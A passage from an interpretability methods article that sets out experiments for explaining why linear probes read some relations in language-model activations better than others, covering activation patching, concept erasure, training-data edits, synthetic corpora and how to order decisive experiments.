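Here *h*₁ comes from the run that supplies the information and *h*₂ from the run that receives it. If the probe reads a relation that the model uses, patching from a question about someone's mother into one about their spouse should make the model name the mother. In 2024 work cited by Popovič and Färber, Wang, Whyte and Xu isolated relation information at a prompt's last token and transplanted it into other prompts. Models therefore seem to use relation information at this position, but they may not use the direction that a probe reads.

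### Does a competing relation cause the errors?

If overlapping relations confuse the probe, as Popovič and Färber suggest, removing the competing relation should raise precision. If the model never identified the target relation, removing the competing one should make no difference.

However, erasing the competitor's direction is not a fair test. In the earlier example, where "married", "work together" and "have a child together" share two dimensions, the best linear probe for marriage gets seven of the eight combinations right. Erasing the direction (0, 1) for having a child leaves only the first number, which is 0 or 1 for unmarried pairs and 0.6 or 1.6 for married ones. The best threshold gets only three of these four values right, so accuracy falls from 88% to 75%, even though overlap caused the original error.

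It is better to subtract the competing relation's contribution only where that relation is present. In the example, this means subtracting (0, 1) from pairs with a child. The unmarried pairs are then at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the married pairs are at (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8), so the second number separates the two groups perfectly.

In a real model, the researcher could estimate this contribution from matched texts about invented people, with and without the second relation. The second relation should be equally common among married and unmarried pairs, so that the subtraction itself carries no information about marriage. After the subtraction, the researcher would train a new probe and test it on new texts. As a control, the researcher would subtract a random vector of the same length.

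The subtraction has to change the probe's input. The probe reads the heads' separate contributions, so changing the residual stream after those heads would not affect it. "Spouse" is a better relation to test than "mother", because a text that identifies someone's mother always implies the reverse relation, "child".

If precision did not rise, the estimate of the competing relation might just be poor. Researchers can also check whether the model outputs the correct object for sentences that the probe misclassifies. If it does, it has probably identified the relation, unless it memorized the sentence from Wikipedia.

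### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To answer this, a researcher could erase "child" at the probed token and let the model complete the sentence about Jackie Shroff. If the model uses the erased information, "Tiger" should become less likely. Erasing an irrelevant relation, such as "constellation", should have little effect.

The original probe's weights would be a poor basis for this erasure. With only 80 training sentences and up to 48,000 features, many sets of weights would fit the training data equally well, and removing one set would probably leave the relation readable in other ways. A researcher should therefore fit the erasure on several hundred sentences per relation and check that a new probe fails on held-out sentences, because an unchanged answer is informative only if the relation is no longer readable.

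If the erasure changed the object for "constellation" but not for "spouse", the probe might be reading information about spouses that the model doesn't use. If it changed the object for both, the model would be using the probed information in both cases, so the difference in precision would need another explanation.

### Recombine the parts of an LRE

In their October 2026 study, Rohweder and colleagues also intervened on linear relational embeddings (LREs). To find out which part of an LRE captures the relation, they combined one relation's constant with another relation's subject term, the part of the formula that depends on the subject.

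They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which OLMo-3-7B knew both. For Australia, the question is whether the capital constant combined with the largest-city subject term gives Canberra or Sydney. They also tested 24 athletes, using the relations for their sport and their position. The table shows the number of correct answers:

| Constant | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Neutral subject term | Constant alone |
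|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The neutral subject term comes from the same prompt as the entity lens, which names no relation.

The capital constant produced 12 capitals when combined with the largest-city subject term, as many as with its own subject term. The constant alone produced none. In the LRE, the constant therefore seems to determine which relation the answer belongs to, and the subject term seems to determine which country it is about.

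This division is incomplete. When Rohweder and colleagues swapped the subject term, the largest-city constant gave four fewer correct answers. A subject term from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, so subject terms from different relations are not fully interchangeable. The terms for capitals and largest cities may work well in each other's place because both relations have cities as objects.

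The exact match at 12 is also partly luck. When Rohweder and colleagues recalculated the constants 500 times from other subjects, the capital constant averaged 10.7 correct answers with its own subject term and 9.7 with the other. They had chosen β = 3 after inspecting an earlier version of the experiment that included the same athletes and 7 of the 22 countries, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

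The experiment does not show whether the model itself separates relation and subject in this way. Rohweder and colleagues swapped terms in a formula that approximates the model; they did not change the model's activations during a run. Even the unmodified LRE failed on 10 of the 22 capitals that the model gave correctly. To test the model, a researcher could patch relation information from a question about Australia's capital into one about its largest city, and check whether the answer changes from Sydney to Canberra.

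### Side effects on other concepts

An erased direction may contain more than the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe will usually give weight to features that merely correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Erasing the probe's direction therefore also removes some of those features. In the worst case, repeated erasure destroys everything the model needs for its task.

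In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues controlled for general damage by removing the same number of random directions. LEACE limits the damage by making the smallest change needed to erase the concept. But neither separates correlated concepts. If married couples in the data work together more often than other pairs, LEACE removes part of "work together" along with "married". The remedy is to fit the erasure on crossed data and then measure its effect on both concepts.

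More recent work by Mueller and colleagues shows why that measurement is necessary. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a long list. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, such as tense, in the generated sentences, so they seemed well separated. The researchers then set the best feature for each concept to five times its normal maximum and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects.

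They calculated selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the unintended effects together were usually larger than the intended one. The unusually strong setting may have caused some of the unintended effects.

Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. But each feature changed several concepts. A researcher who erases the "spouse" relation should therefore also check the model's answers about children, occupations and birthplaces, even if the directions look separate.

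### Dormant pathways

Patching can change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Suppose a model's activations include two numbers. The first is 1 for sentences about mothers and −1 for sentences about spouses, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 in both kinds of sentence. Copying either number alone from one kind of sentence to the other therefore doesn't change the answer.

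A researcher might now copy the part along the direction (1, 1) from a mother sentence, (1, 0), into a spouse sentence, (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), and its part along (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the patched activations are (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the answer changes with it. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this direction to distinguish the relations.

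In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that explanations most researchers would accept also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in real models to how those experiments trained and evaluated the directions.

Whichever definition is right, the example suggests two useful checks. The first is to patch the whole activation, which has no effect in the example. A direction is suspicious if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The second is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch only the rest, which also has no effect in the example.

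The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. It is lower for a probe trained on relation labels, which is unlikely to give much weight to a number that never varies. But the probe may still use a number that the model doesn't. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed unintended pathways among the limits of changing activations, so a successful intervention shows that a direction can influence the output but not that it explains how the model normally works.

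### Maps that fit anything

Some researchers test a complete hypothesis about how a model solves a task. They write it as a simple algorithm, such as "identify the relation, then look up the object", and learn a map between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. They then change the activations that the map matches to one variable. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as support for the hypothesis.

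Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can become too easy to pass. In Barez and colleagues' summary, a sufficiently complex map can match even a randomly initialised network to the chosen algorithm. The map itself can then perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the model.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple maps, typically linear ones, but this assumes the model represents the variables linearly. This assumption is a particular problem for the overlap explanation, which depends on a linear probe failing. A researcher who needs a nonlinear map should therefore fit the same kind of map to two controls, an untrained model and a deliberately wrong algorithm. If the map does equally well in the controls, its success is not evidence for the hypothesis. The map should also work on relations and entities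 that were not in its training data.

### Unfamiliar activations and the chess study

An intervention can also hurt a model's performance by producing activations that never otherwise occur. In the first example of erasure, the result, (1.6, 0), matches none of the possible combinations of relations. A model might fail on such activations even if it didn't need the erased concept.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, used several interventions together to deal with this. The study concerns latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its own activations back in as input instead of writing its reasoning in words. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce four of these silent "thoughts" before choosing a chess move, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. To test whether the model used the thoughts, Kshirsagar replaced or removed them and counted legal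 moves:

| Change to the four thoughts | Before reinforcement learning (100 positions) | After (100 positions) | After (1,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| Average thought from other boards | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Replaced with zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

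The collapse must come mainly from the zeros themselves, which the model never receives in normal use. Replacing the thoughts with random vectors, which contain no information about the board, made no statistically significant difference, and removing the thoughts altogether lowered performance by only two percentage points in the larger test. With zeros, only 19% of the model's answers were in the required format, which suggests a general breakdown rather than a loss of chess information. A test with zeros alone would have suggested that the model depends heavily on its thoughts.

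The padding tokens illustrate the same problem. Kshirsagar added them to keep the text the same length after removing the thoughts. But the model had learned to ignore padding, and forcing it to attend to these tokens did more harm than removing the thoughts.

A separate measurement supports this interpretation. Thoughts for different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so they contained little information about any particular board.

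Kshirsagar also concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust. With activations replaced by zeros, the model kept 16% of its usual rate of legal moves after reinforcement learning, compared with 2% before. This conclusion is less certain, because the replacement lowered the rate by 49 percentage points after reinforcement learning and 47 before, and the study covers only one training run.

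Yang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern but reached the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), which Kshirsagar discusses. They tested silent reasoning on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when they substituted zeros, by 19 points when they skipped the silent step, and by 9.5 points when they substituted random vectors of the same length. They concluded that the model needs the step. The loss from random vectors is a reason to take this seriously, since random vectors caused no clear loss in the chess model. But they tested only problems that the undisturbed model had solved, so any change could only lower the score. Testing small, harmless changes on the same problems would show how much of the loss comes from this selection.

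For "spouse", a comparable set of interventions could replace only the part of the activations that carries the relation, leaving the rest of the sentence's activations alone:

| Replacement | Expected result if the model uses this part |
|---|---|
| The same part from another "spouse" sentence | The answer stays the same |
| The same part from a "mother" sentence | The answer shifts towards the subject's mother |
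| The average over all sixteen relations | The correct answer becomes less likely |
| A random vector of the same length | The correct answer becomes less likely, with no shift towards the mother |

The first two replacements are the most informative because both use activations that the model itself produces. If they do equal harm, the disturbance is probably the cause, rather than the change of relation. If only the "mother" replacement changes the answer, and does so for many subjects, the model very likely uses this part of its activations to choose which fact to recall.

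## Change the training data

Training sets a model's weights, and the weights determine the activations a probe reads. Rewriting test sentences or overwriting activations doesn't change the weights, so neither can show why training made "constellation" easier to read than "spouse". To find out, researchers have to train models on different text and compare them.

Training a model takes a lot of compute, so much of the evidence comes from methods that need less. The best-studied hypothesis is that a model learns a fact, and stores it in linear form, because the fact's subject and object often appear together (co-occur) in the training text. This is one version of the training-frequency explanation for Popovič and Färber's correlations. Researchers have tested it with statistical estimates, measurements during training and edited training text.

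### Estimate the effect without retraining

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied 32 models, such as BERT, that fill in a hidden word in a sentence. They could search the text these models were trained on. One hypothesis was that a model tends to choose the object that appears most often with the subject in the training text, regardless of how the sentence relates the two.

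They began with a causal diagram, in which an arrow stands for an assumed direct effect and a missing arrow for the assumption that there is none. In simplified form, the main path is:

facts in the world → co-occurrence counts → training text → model → answer

The number of joint appearances is a confounder. A pair with a high count is more likely to be the subject's most frequent pair, and it also gives the model more chances to memorise the fact. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared objects with similar counts, using five bands from 0–1 to more than 1,000:

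effect = sum over bands (difference within the band × the band's share of all pairs)

Here is an invented example with two bands. The "top object" is the object that appears most often with its subject, and the "runner-up" is the second most frequent.

| Joint appearances | Top objects | Model chooses them | Runners-up | Model chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | 20 | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| many | 30 | 60% | 10 | 40% |

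Without adjustment, the model chooses top objects 44% of the time and runners-up 16%, a difference of 28 percentage points. Adjusting for counts reduces the difference to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points. The other 14 points arise because top objects tend to have higher counts.

The estimated effect was 18.5 points in the smaller of two standard BERT models. It averaged 17.8 points in 25 other BERT models with different random starting weights, and was within half a point of zero in untrained models. It varied by relation, from almost nothing for people's occupations to 58 points for the manufacturers of products.

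The most frequent object is often the correct one, so Elazar and colleagues included prompts for which that object is usually wrong, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.2 points. But some of these prompts just add a "not", as in "Paris is not the capital of". A model that had learned the fact but ignored the "not" would still answer "France", so the estimates may overstate how much the models rely on co-occurrence alone.

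The more basic weakness, which all statistical adjustment shares, is that the diagram may leave out a confounder. For example, writers may mention a product's manufacturer more often than any other company, and also in plainer sentences. The plainer wording could then account for part of the 58 points.

### Follow linear form through training

Merullo and colleagues studied the second half of the hypothesis, that co-occurrence leads to linear form. They correlated co-occurrence with the quality of each relation's LRE, and also measured how LREs developed during training, using eight checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They searched the training batches for about 10,000 terms to count how often each subject and object had appeared together by each checkpoint.

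Once a relation's pairs had appeared together often enough on average, over 90% of edits based on its LRE switched the model's answer to the intended one. The threshold was about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs, and three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

Relations that passed the threshold early were very likely to have good LREs early. This is evidence against the idea that LREs only need a certain amount of training to form, because they would then form as late for frequent relations as for rare ones. But Merullo and colleagues didn't choose which pairs were frequent. Countries and their largest cities, for instance, may appear in more consistent wording than companies and their chief executives, and the consistent wording, rather than the frequency,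 could produce the good LREs.

They also trained a statistical model to predict frequency from LRE measurements. After training on OLMo-7B, it estimated 65% of object counts in GPT-J's training text within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for a version that used only how well the language model recalled the facts. The association therefore extends to a model with different training text, but this doesn't establish its cause.

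Stars are an exception. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of LRE edits worked. In Popovič and Färber's study, "constellation" had the highest precision of any relation. That study used other models and a different task, so the results don't contradict each other, but the comparison suggests that a probe can easily classify a relation even when its pairs are rare. Evidence that frequency produces good LREs is therefore not enough to explain probe precision.

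### Edit the text and train again

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed co-occurrence directly in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and continued to answer correctly afterwards.
2. In the stretch of training text just before that checkpoint, find every document that mentions both the subject and the object.
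3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length.
4. Return to the start of the stretch, train again on the edited text in the same order, and compare the result with a rerun on the original text.

They did this for 12 relations, such as capital cities, in two early stretches of each model's training, and repeated every run five times. Replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents lowered accuracy on the chosen facts but barely changed it on other facts. Co-occurrence just before a fact is learned therefore helps the model learn it.

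But recent co-occurrence was far from the whole explanation. If it had been entirely responsible for the learning, accuracy should have fallen to that of always choosing the relation's most common object. Instead, accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 points above that baseline. Nadkarni and colleagues also replaced every document that mentioned either name. This suppressed learning completely, but it required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

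The remaining learning could have come from earlier text, from chains of facts across several documents, or from similar entities. The search also matched only exact names, so it would have missed a sentence that calls Paris "the French capital". In the opposite experiment, moving documents with both names into an earlier stretch made the model learn more of the facts early, but not all of them.

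Many questions have no obvious subject and object to search for. For three multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues therefore used BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer. They replaced up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked documents per question:

| Test | 1B, original text | 1B, edited text | 7B, original text | 7B, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
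| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

Always choosing the most common answer position would score 25% to 28%, so much of the learning remained here too.

The columns for the original text show why the rerun is needed. Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered correctly at that checkpoint, but after reruns on the unchanged text it answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. They attribute such differences to random variation in how training is distributed across processors. Comparing the edited runs with the original model's 100% would have exaggerated the effect of the edits by 10 to 22 percentage points.

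Replacing documents also makes the two names rarer, so it changes more than co-occurrence. A more precise edit would swap objects between documents, which would keep each name as frequent as before but remove the original pairs. In a study of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues changed the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. This comparably small edit altered less than 1% of the tokens and reduced the bias.

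These experiments measured whether the models answered correctly but did not test whether they stored facts in linear form. Fitting LREs and training probes on the original and edited checkpoints would test that part of the hypothesis.

### What cheap substitutes give up

The ideal experiment would train the model of interest from scratch many times, changing one property of its text. König and colleagues use four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe what researchers lose when they do something cheaper:

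| Validity | Question | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the amount of data? | Two training runs on identical text produce different models |
| Internal | Does the estimate reflect a causal effect? | Frequent pairs also appear in plainer sentences |
| External | Does the effect also occur in the model of interest? | Early checkpoints learn differently from nearly finished models |
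| Construct | Do the measurements match the concepts? | A document mentions France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital |

Training smaller models keeps the experiment controlled and makes it practical to repeat. The main risk is that the results may not hold for larger models. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite cases in which such predictions failed after the mix of training text changed. Researchers can find out whether an effect persists at a larger size only by testing a larger model.

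Researchers can also fine-tune the finished, full-sized model on new facts. This mainly threatens construct validity, as in the earlier example of leaked private text. *Rewriting History* has a milder version of this problem, since its edits cover only a short stretch of training.

Comparing published models avoids training altogether but leaves the hidden confounders described earlier, which threaten internal validity.

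### Run many experiments at once

A single training run can also contain several experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, inserted the material for ten experiments into one run of 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text. The largest model they trained this way had 2.7 billion parameters. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced their main findings. On questions unrelated to the experiments, their main model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the same model trained without the insertions.

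In one experiment, a model was trained on facts about fictional entities and ended up answering 25% of questions about them correctly. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to each fact and adjusted how often the fact would appear next. Although this method is good for teaching a model facts, it is a poor way to measure the effect of frequency, because the algorithm repeats a fact more often when the model is slow to learn it. A researcher should instead assign each fact a frequency at random before training, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 appearances.

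The main weakness of this approach is that all the experiments share one set of weights, so one may affect another's result. To test for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly train an existing checkpoint on the material for one experiment and measure the outcomes of all the others. On common benchmarks, they found that training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects of this kind among their own experiments. Because this check involves only brief training, it may miss effects that build up over a full run.

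Shared weights are a particular problem for Popovič and Färber's question because, under the superposition explanation, relations interfere with each other. If a researcher gave half of the relations in one model a second link between the same entities, this might also disturb the other relations, and the difference between the two halves would then understate the effect. Testing this explanation therefore requires separate models. A single run is better suited to testing frequency, with invented facts that have little to do with each other.

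### More relations, same number of facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained separate small models on random facts about artificial entities. They searched for the smallest model dimension, the length of the list of activations at each token, with which a one-layer transformer could memorise every fact. In one experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of relations. The last two columns are calculations from their set-up:

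| Relations | Entities | Smallest dimension | Total parameters | Relations per linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,216 | 6.0 | 55,800 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 15.3 | 50,200 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 576 | 38.0 | 40,400 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 144 | 46.3 | 36,100 | 1.44 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 33,600 | 1.99 |

The necessary dimension rose almost eightfold between 1 and 64 relations. To keep the number of facts fixed, Basareh and colleagues reduced the number of entities as they added relations. This also reduced the number of possible objects and, towards the upper end of the range, increased the number of relations between the same two entities. Like Popovič and Färber's sixteen relations, these datasets differ in several properties at once, so the rise doesn't by itself show that relations interfere with each other and need more room.

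A simpler explanation is that the model needs enough parameters to store the facts. It has a separate list of parameters for each entity, so 9,216 entities with six parameters each provide about 55,000. With only 144 entities, each list must be longer to compensate for having fewer lists. The total number of parameters still falls, partly because each fact contains less information. Identifying one of 9,216 objects takes about 13.2 bits, while identifying one of 144 takes 7.2. By this calculation, every model in the table stores between 1.8 and 2.2 bits per parameter.

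The experiment measures capacity, meaning how small a model can be and still recall everything. Basareh and colleagues trained no probes, so the experiment doesn't show what a linear probe can read. They also looked for the smallest model that worked, where interference is most likely, so a larger model could keep the same relations apart.

In other experiments, Basareh and colleagues used symmetric relations, so every fact also appeared in reverse. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of facts per training step, these facts needed the same dimension as random ones. After more thorough tuning, the symmetric facts needed a smaller dimension in all but the smallest datasets. A badly tuned experiment could therefore miss a real effect of reverse facts, which matters for relations such as "mother" and "child".

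### Design a synthetic corpus

A synthetic corpus is training text that a researcher generates from invented facts. The researcher can set each of the three properties in Popovič and Färber's study separately. Unlike invented entities in test sentences, invented training facts also determine what the model learns.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated groups of people linked by relations such as "father" and "friend", described each group in short paragraphs, and trained small models on them from scratch. They then had the models complete statements about new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Models trained on one paragraph per group completed 13.5% of these inverse statements correctly, compared with 95% for models trained on ten differently worded paragraphs per group.

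Varied wording may have helped the models learn a general rule, but each extra paragraph also repeated the same facts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. An experiment for the sixteen relations should hold constant the number of times each fact appears.

Suppose the corpus has 1,000 subjects and 16 relations, which gives 16,000 facts, and states each fact 100 times. The researcher would vary three properties:

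| Property | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-set size | 50 objects | 500 objects |
| Relations per linked pair | 1 | 2 |
| Phrasings per relation | 2 | 20 |

Crossing them gives eight corpora. All relations in a corpus would draw on the same pool of objects, so the type of object could not reveal the relation.

For subject-object pairs with two relations, the researcher would randomly sort the sixteen relations into eight pairs for each subject and give both relations in a pair the same object. Random sorting is important because if the same two relations shared an object for every subject, the model could learn one and copy its answers to the other.

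Holding facts and repetitions constant does not control how often two names appear together or how often each name appears. Two entities linked by two relations would appear together 200 times instead of 100. To equalise these counts, the corpora with one relation per pair need neutral text that mentions both names without linking them, such as lists of names. The other corpora then need the same names in separate texts, so that each name remains equally frequent across corpora.

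Each object would also appear ten times as often in a pool of 50 as in a pool of 500. Answer-set size may affect a model in practice through this difference in frequency, so the main experiment should keep it. A further set of corpora could add neutral mentions of the objects in the larger pool to even out the frequencies. If the effect of answer-set size then disappeared, object frequency would be the likely mediator.

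The researcher should generate new facts and new starting weights for each of five runs per corpus, which makes 40 models. The unit of analysis is the model, and each property would have 20 models at each setting. If precision typically varied by 3 points between otherwise identical models, the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect would be:

2.8 × 3 × √(2/20) = 2.7 points

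Detecting an interaction between two properties would require a difference twice as large. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with narrower and wider models, since directions are most likely to overlap in narrow ones. Each corpus should get the same amount of tuning.

After training, the researcher would train probes on five sentences per relation, as Popovič and Färber did. The test sentences can put all the words that express the relation before the object, so the fill-in-the-blanks prompt is unnecessary. They should also mention other people and relations, as natural sentences do. Otherwise, the probes might be almost perfect in every condition.

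The twenty phrasings in the high setting should include the two from the low setting. The researcher can then test every model on those two phrasings. Any difference between the settings would have to come from training, because the probe would have the same cues in both. If the models trained on twenty phrasings were tested on all twenty, the effect of training would be mixed with the effect of more varied test sentences.

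Recording how often each model gives the correct object would also be useful. If a second relation between the same entities lowered the probe's precision but not the model's accuracy, this would support the explanation that overlapping directions cause the probe's errors. If both fell, the model itself would probably be failing to distinguish the relations.

### From small models to large ones

Several features of this design might make its results specific to small models. The facts are random, whereas real names often contain clues to a person's nationality or family. Real text expresses thousands of relations in far more than twenty ways, and many facts appear only a few times. Popovič and Färber's models were also further trained to follow instructions, which could change how they represent relations.

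An effect may also appear only when the training corpus is large enough. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with ten paragraphs per group suddenly became able to complete statements about new people once the training text included more than about 2,000 groups. A researcher who used only a corpus just below such a threshold could conclude that a property has no effect, even though it would have a large effect in a larger corpus. The researcher should therefore use several corpus sizes as well as several model sizes.

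As an intermediate step, the researcher could insert the synthetic facts into the ordinary training text of an open model with about a billion parameters. At 15 tokens per sentence, the 1.6 million factual sentences in one corpus contain about 24 million tokens, close to the 26 million that Bordt and Pawelczyk used for their fictional entities. To keep the corpora from interfering with each other, the researcher could train a separate model on each of the two corpora that differed most in the small experiments, using the same ordinary text for both models. Two runs would give only a rough estimate, but they could show whether a large effect persists when the model has much else to learn.

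## Choose the decisive experiments and word the claim

Few research groups could run every experiment described so far, and they don't need to. An experiment can help choose between two explanations only if the explanations predict different results. Researchers should therefore write down what each explanation predicts before they decide which experiments to run.

### What each explanation predicts

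The outcome in the table below is the gap in precision between an easy relation, such as "constellation", and a hard one, such as "spouse". In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this gap is 59 percentage points. The seven experiments are:

- **Unrelated labels:** replace the labels most similar to the hard relation, and add a "none of these" label so that the probe can't succeed by elimination.
- **200 examples:** train the probe on 200 sentences per relation instead of five.
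- **No cue words:** remove words that suggest a relation without stating it.
- **Neutral names:** replace real names with labels such as "Item A".
- **One relation per pair:** use texts about invented people, and remove any second relation between the same two people.
- **Relation erased:** remove everything about the relation that a linear probe can read from the activations.
- **Equal frequency:** train new models on text that states every fact equally often.

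| Explanation | Unrelated labels | 200 examples | No cue words | Neutral names | One relation per pair | Relation erased | Equal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic relation | same | same | same | same | same | closes | same |
| Overlapping directions | may shrink | same | same | same | shrinks | closes | same |
| Cues used by the probe | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | same | same | closes | same |
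| Cues used by the model | may shrink | same | shrinks | same | same | closes | same |
| Confusable labels | shrinks | may shrink | same | same | same | closes | same |
| Training frequency | same | same | same | may shrink | same | closes | shrinks |
| Subject's representation | shrinks | same | same | shrinks | same | closes | same |
| Too few examples | may shrink | shrinks | same | same | same | closes | same |

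"May shrink" means the explanation is compatible with either result. The predictions are inferences from the causal chains described earlier, so a researcher who understands an explanation differently should change its row before running the experiment.

Only the overlapping-directions explanation predicts a smaller gap when each pair has one relation. Subtracting the competing relation from the activations would test the same prediction, but the texts take less work, so it makes sense to start with them. The two cue-based explanations differ in the second column because more examples would show the probe more cue words but wouldn't help a model that fails to recognise the relation.

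Erasing the relation doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a successful erasure lowers precision to chance for every relation and closes the gap, whatever caused it. Erasure instead helps test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

The row for generic relations has "same" in all the other columns, so these experiments could support that explanation only by eliminating the rest, which is weak support because the list of explanations may be incomplete. A better test is to check the model's own answers, using short texts that introduce several invented people and describe how they are related. If the relation is too vague for the model to identify, the model should often name the wrong person.

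### Strong inference and its limits

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) recommends a cycle in which scientists list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and then divide the surviving hypotheses into more specific ones. In one of his examples, benzene should have five versions with two substituted atoms if its bonds alternate between two kinds, but only three if all its bonds are equivalent. Chemists found three, which ruled out alternating bonds.

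Platt also suggests asking of any experiment which hypothesis it could disprove. For the erasure experiment, the answer is none of the eight.

*Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?* reports severe criticism of Platt's article for idealising certain fields and for its treatment of the history and philosophy of science. A more specific problem here is that a probe can have low precision for several reasons at once, whereas benzene's bonds could not be both alternating and equivalent. Excluding one explanation for the "spouse" relation also doesn't exclude it for "part of".

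### Start with cheap experiments

The order of the experiments should depend on their cost and on how many explanations each could eliminate:

| Experiment | What it requires | Most informative negative result | Explanations it would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | rerunning the published code | errors are spread evenly over all labels | confusable labels |
| Unrelated labels | rerunning the code with other labels | the gap stays the same | confusable labels, cues used by the probe, subject's representation |
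| 200 examples | rerunning the code with more sentences | the gap stays the same | cues used by the probe, too few examples |
| Rewritten texts, including contrasts within a relation | new sentences and checks on their quality | the gap stays the same in all three versions | both kinds of cue, subject's representation, overlapping directions |
| Subtraction of a competing relation | new code and several hundred sentences per relation | the gap stays the same | overlapping directions |
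| Retraining | dozens of small models | the gap stays the same | training frequency |

The first three experiments need no new data and could together count against four of the eight explanations. Retraining comes last because it takes a lot of compute and tests only one explanation in this table, although no other experiment tests that explanation directly.

Here is one possible path for "spouse", with invented results:

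1. The confusion matrix shows that 90% of the sentences wrongly labelled "spouse" are about mothers or children. Confusable labels remain plausible, but so do other explanations.
2. With unrelated labels, precision rises from 40% to 93%. This counts against generic relations and training frequency, which predict little change.
3. With the original labels and 200 examples, precision rises only to 46%. This counts against too few examples and cues used by the probe.
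4. Removing cue words and names barely lowers precision for "constellation". This counts against cues used by the model and the subject's representation.
5. In texts about invented couples, precision is the same with and without a second relation. This counts against overlapping directions and leaves confusable labels.

The researcher could next ask why the probe confuses these labels. It may be unable to distinguish marriage from parenthood, or it may detect both but pick the relation between the wrong two people. Many sentences, like the one about Jackie Shroff, mention a whole family, so the researcher could compare sentences that mention only two people with sentences that mention more. If precision were much higher with two people, the probe would probably be picking the wrong pair in the other sentences.

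If precision had stayed at 40% in the second step, the researcher would have rejected confusable labels as the explanation at once and looked for a weak signal in the activations instead.

### Estimate shares when several explanations are true

Suppose that both unrelated labels and more examples reduce the gap. Confusable labels and too few examples could then both be part of the cause, and the researcher should estimate how much each contributes. This requires all four combinations. Here are invented values for the gap:

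| Labels | Five examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 59 points | 35 points |
| Unrelated | 20 points | 10 points |

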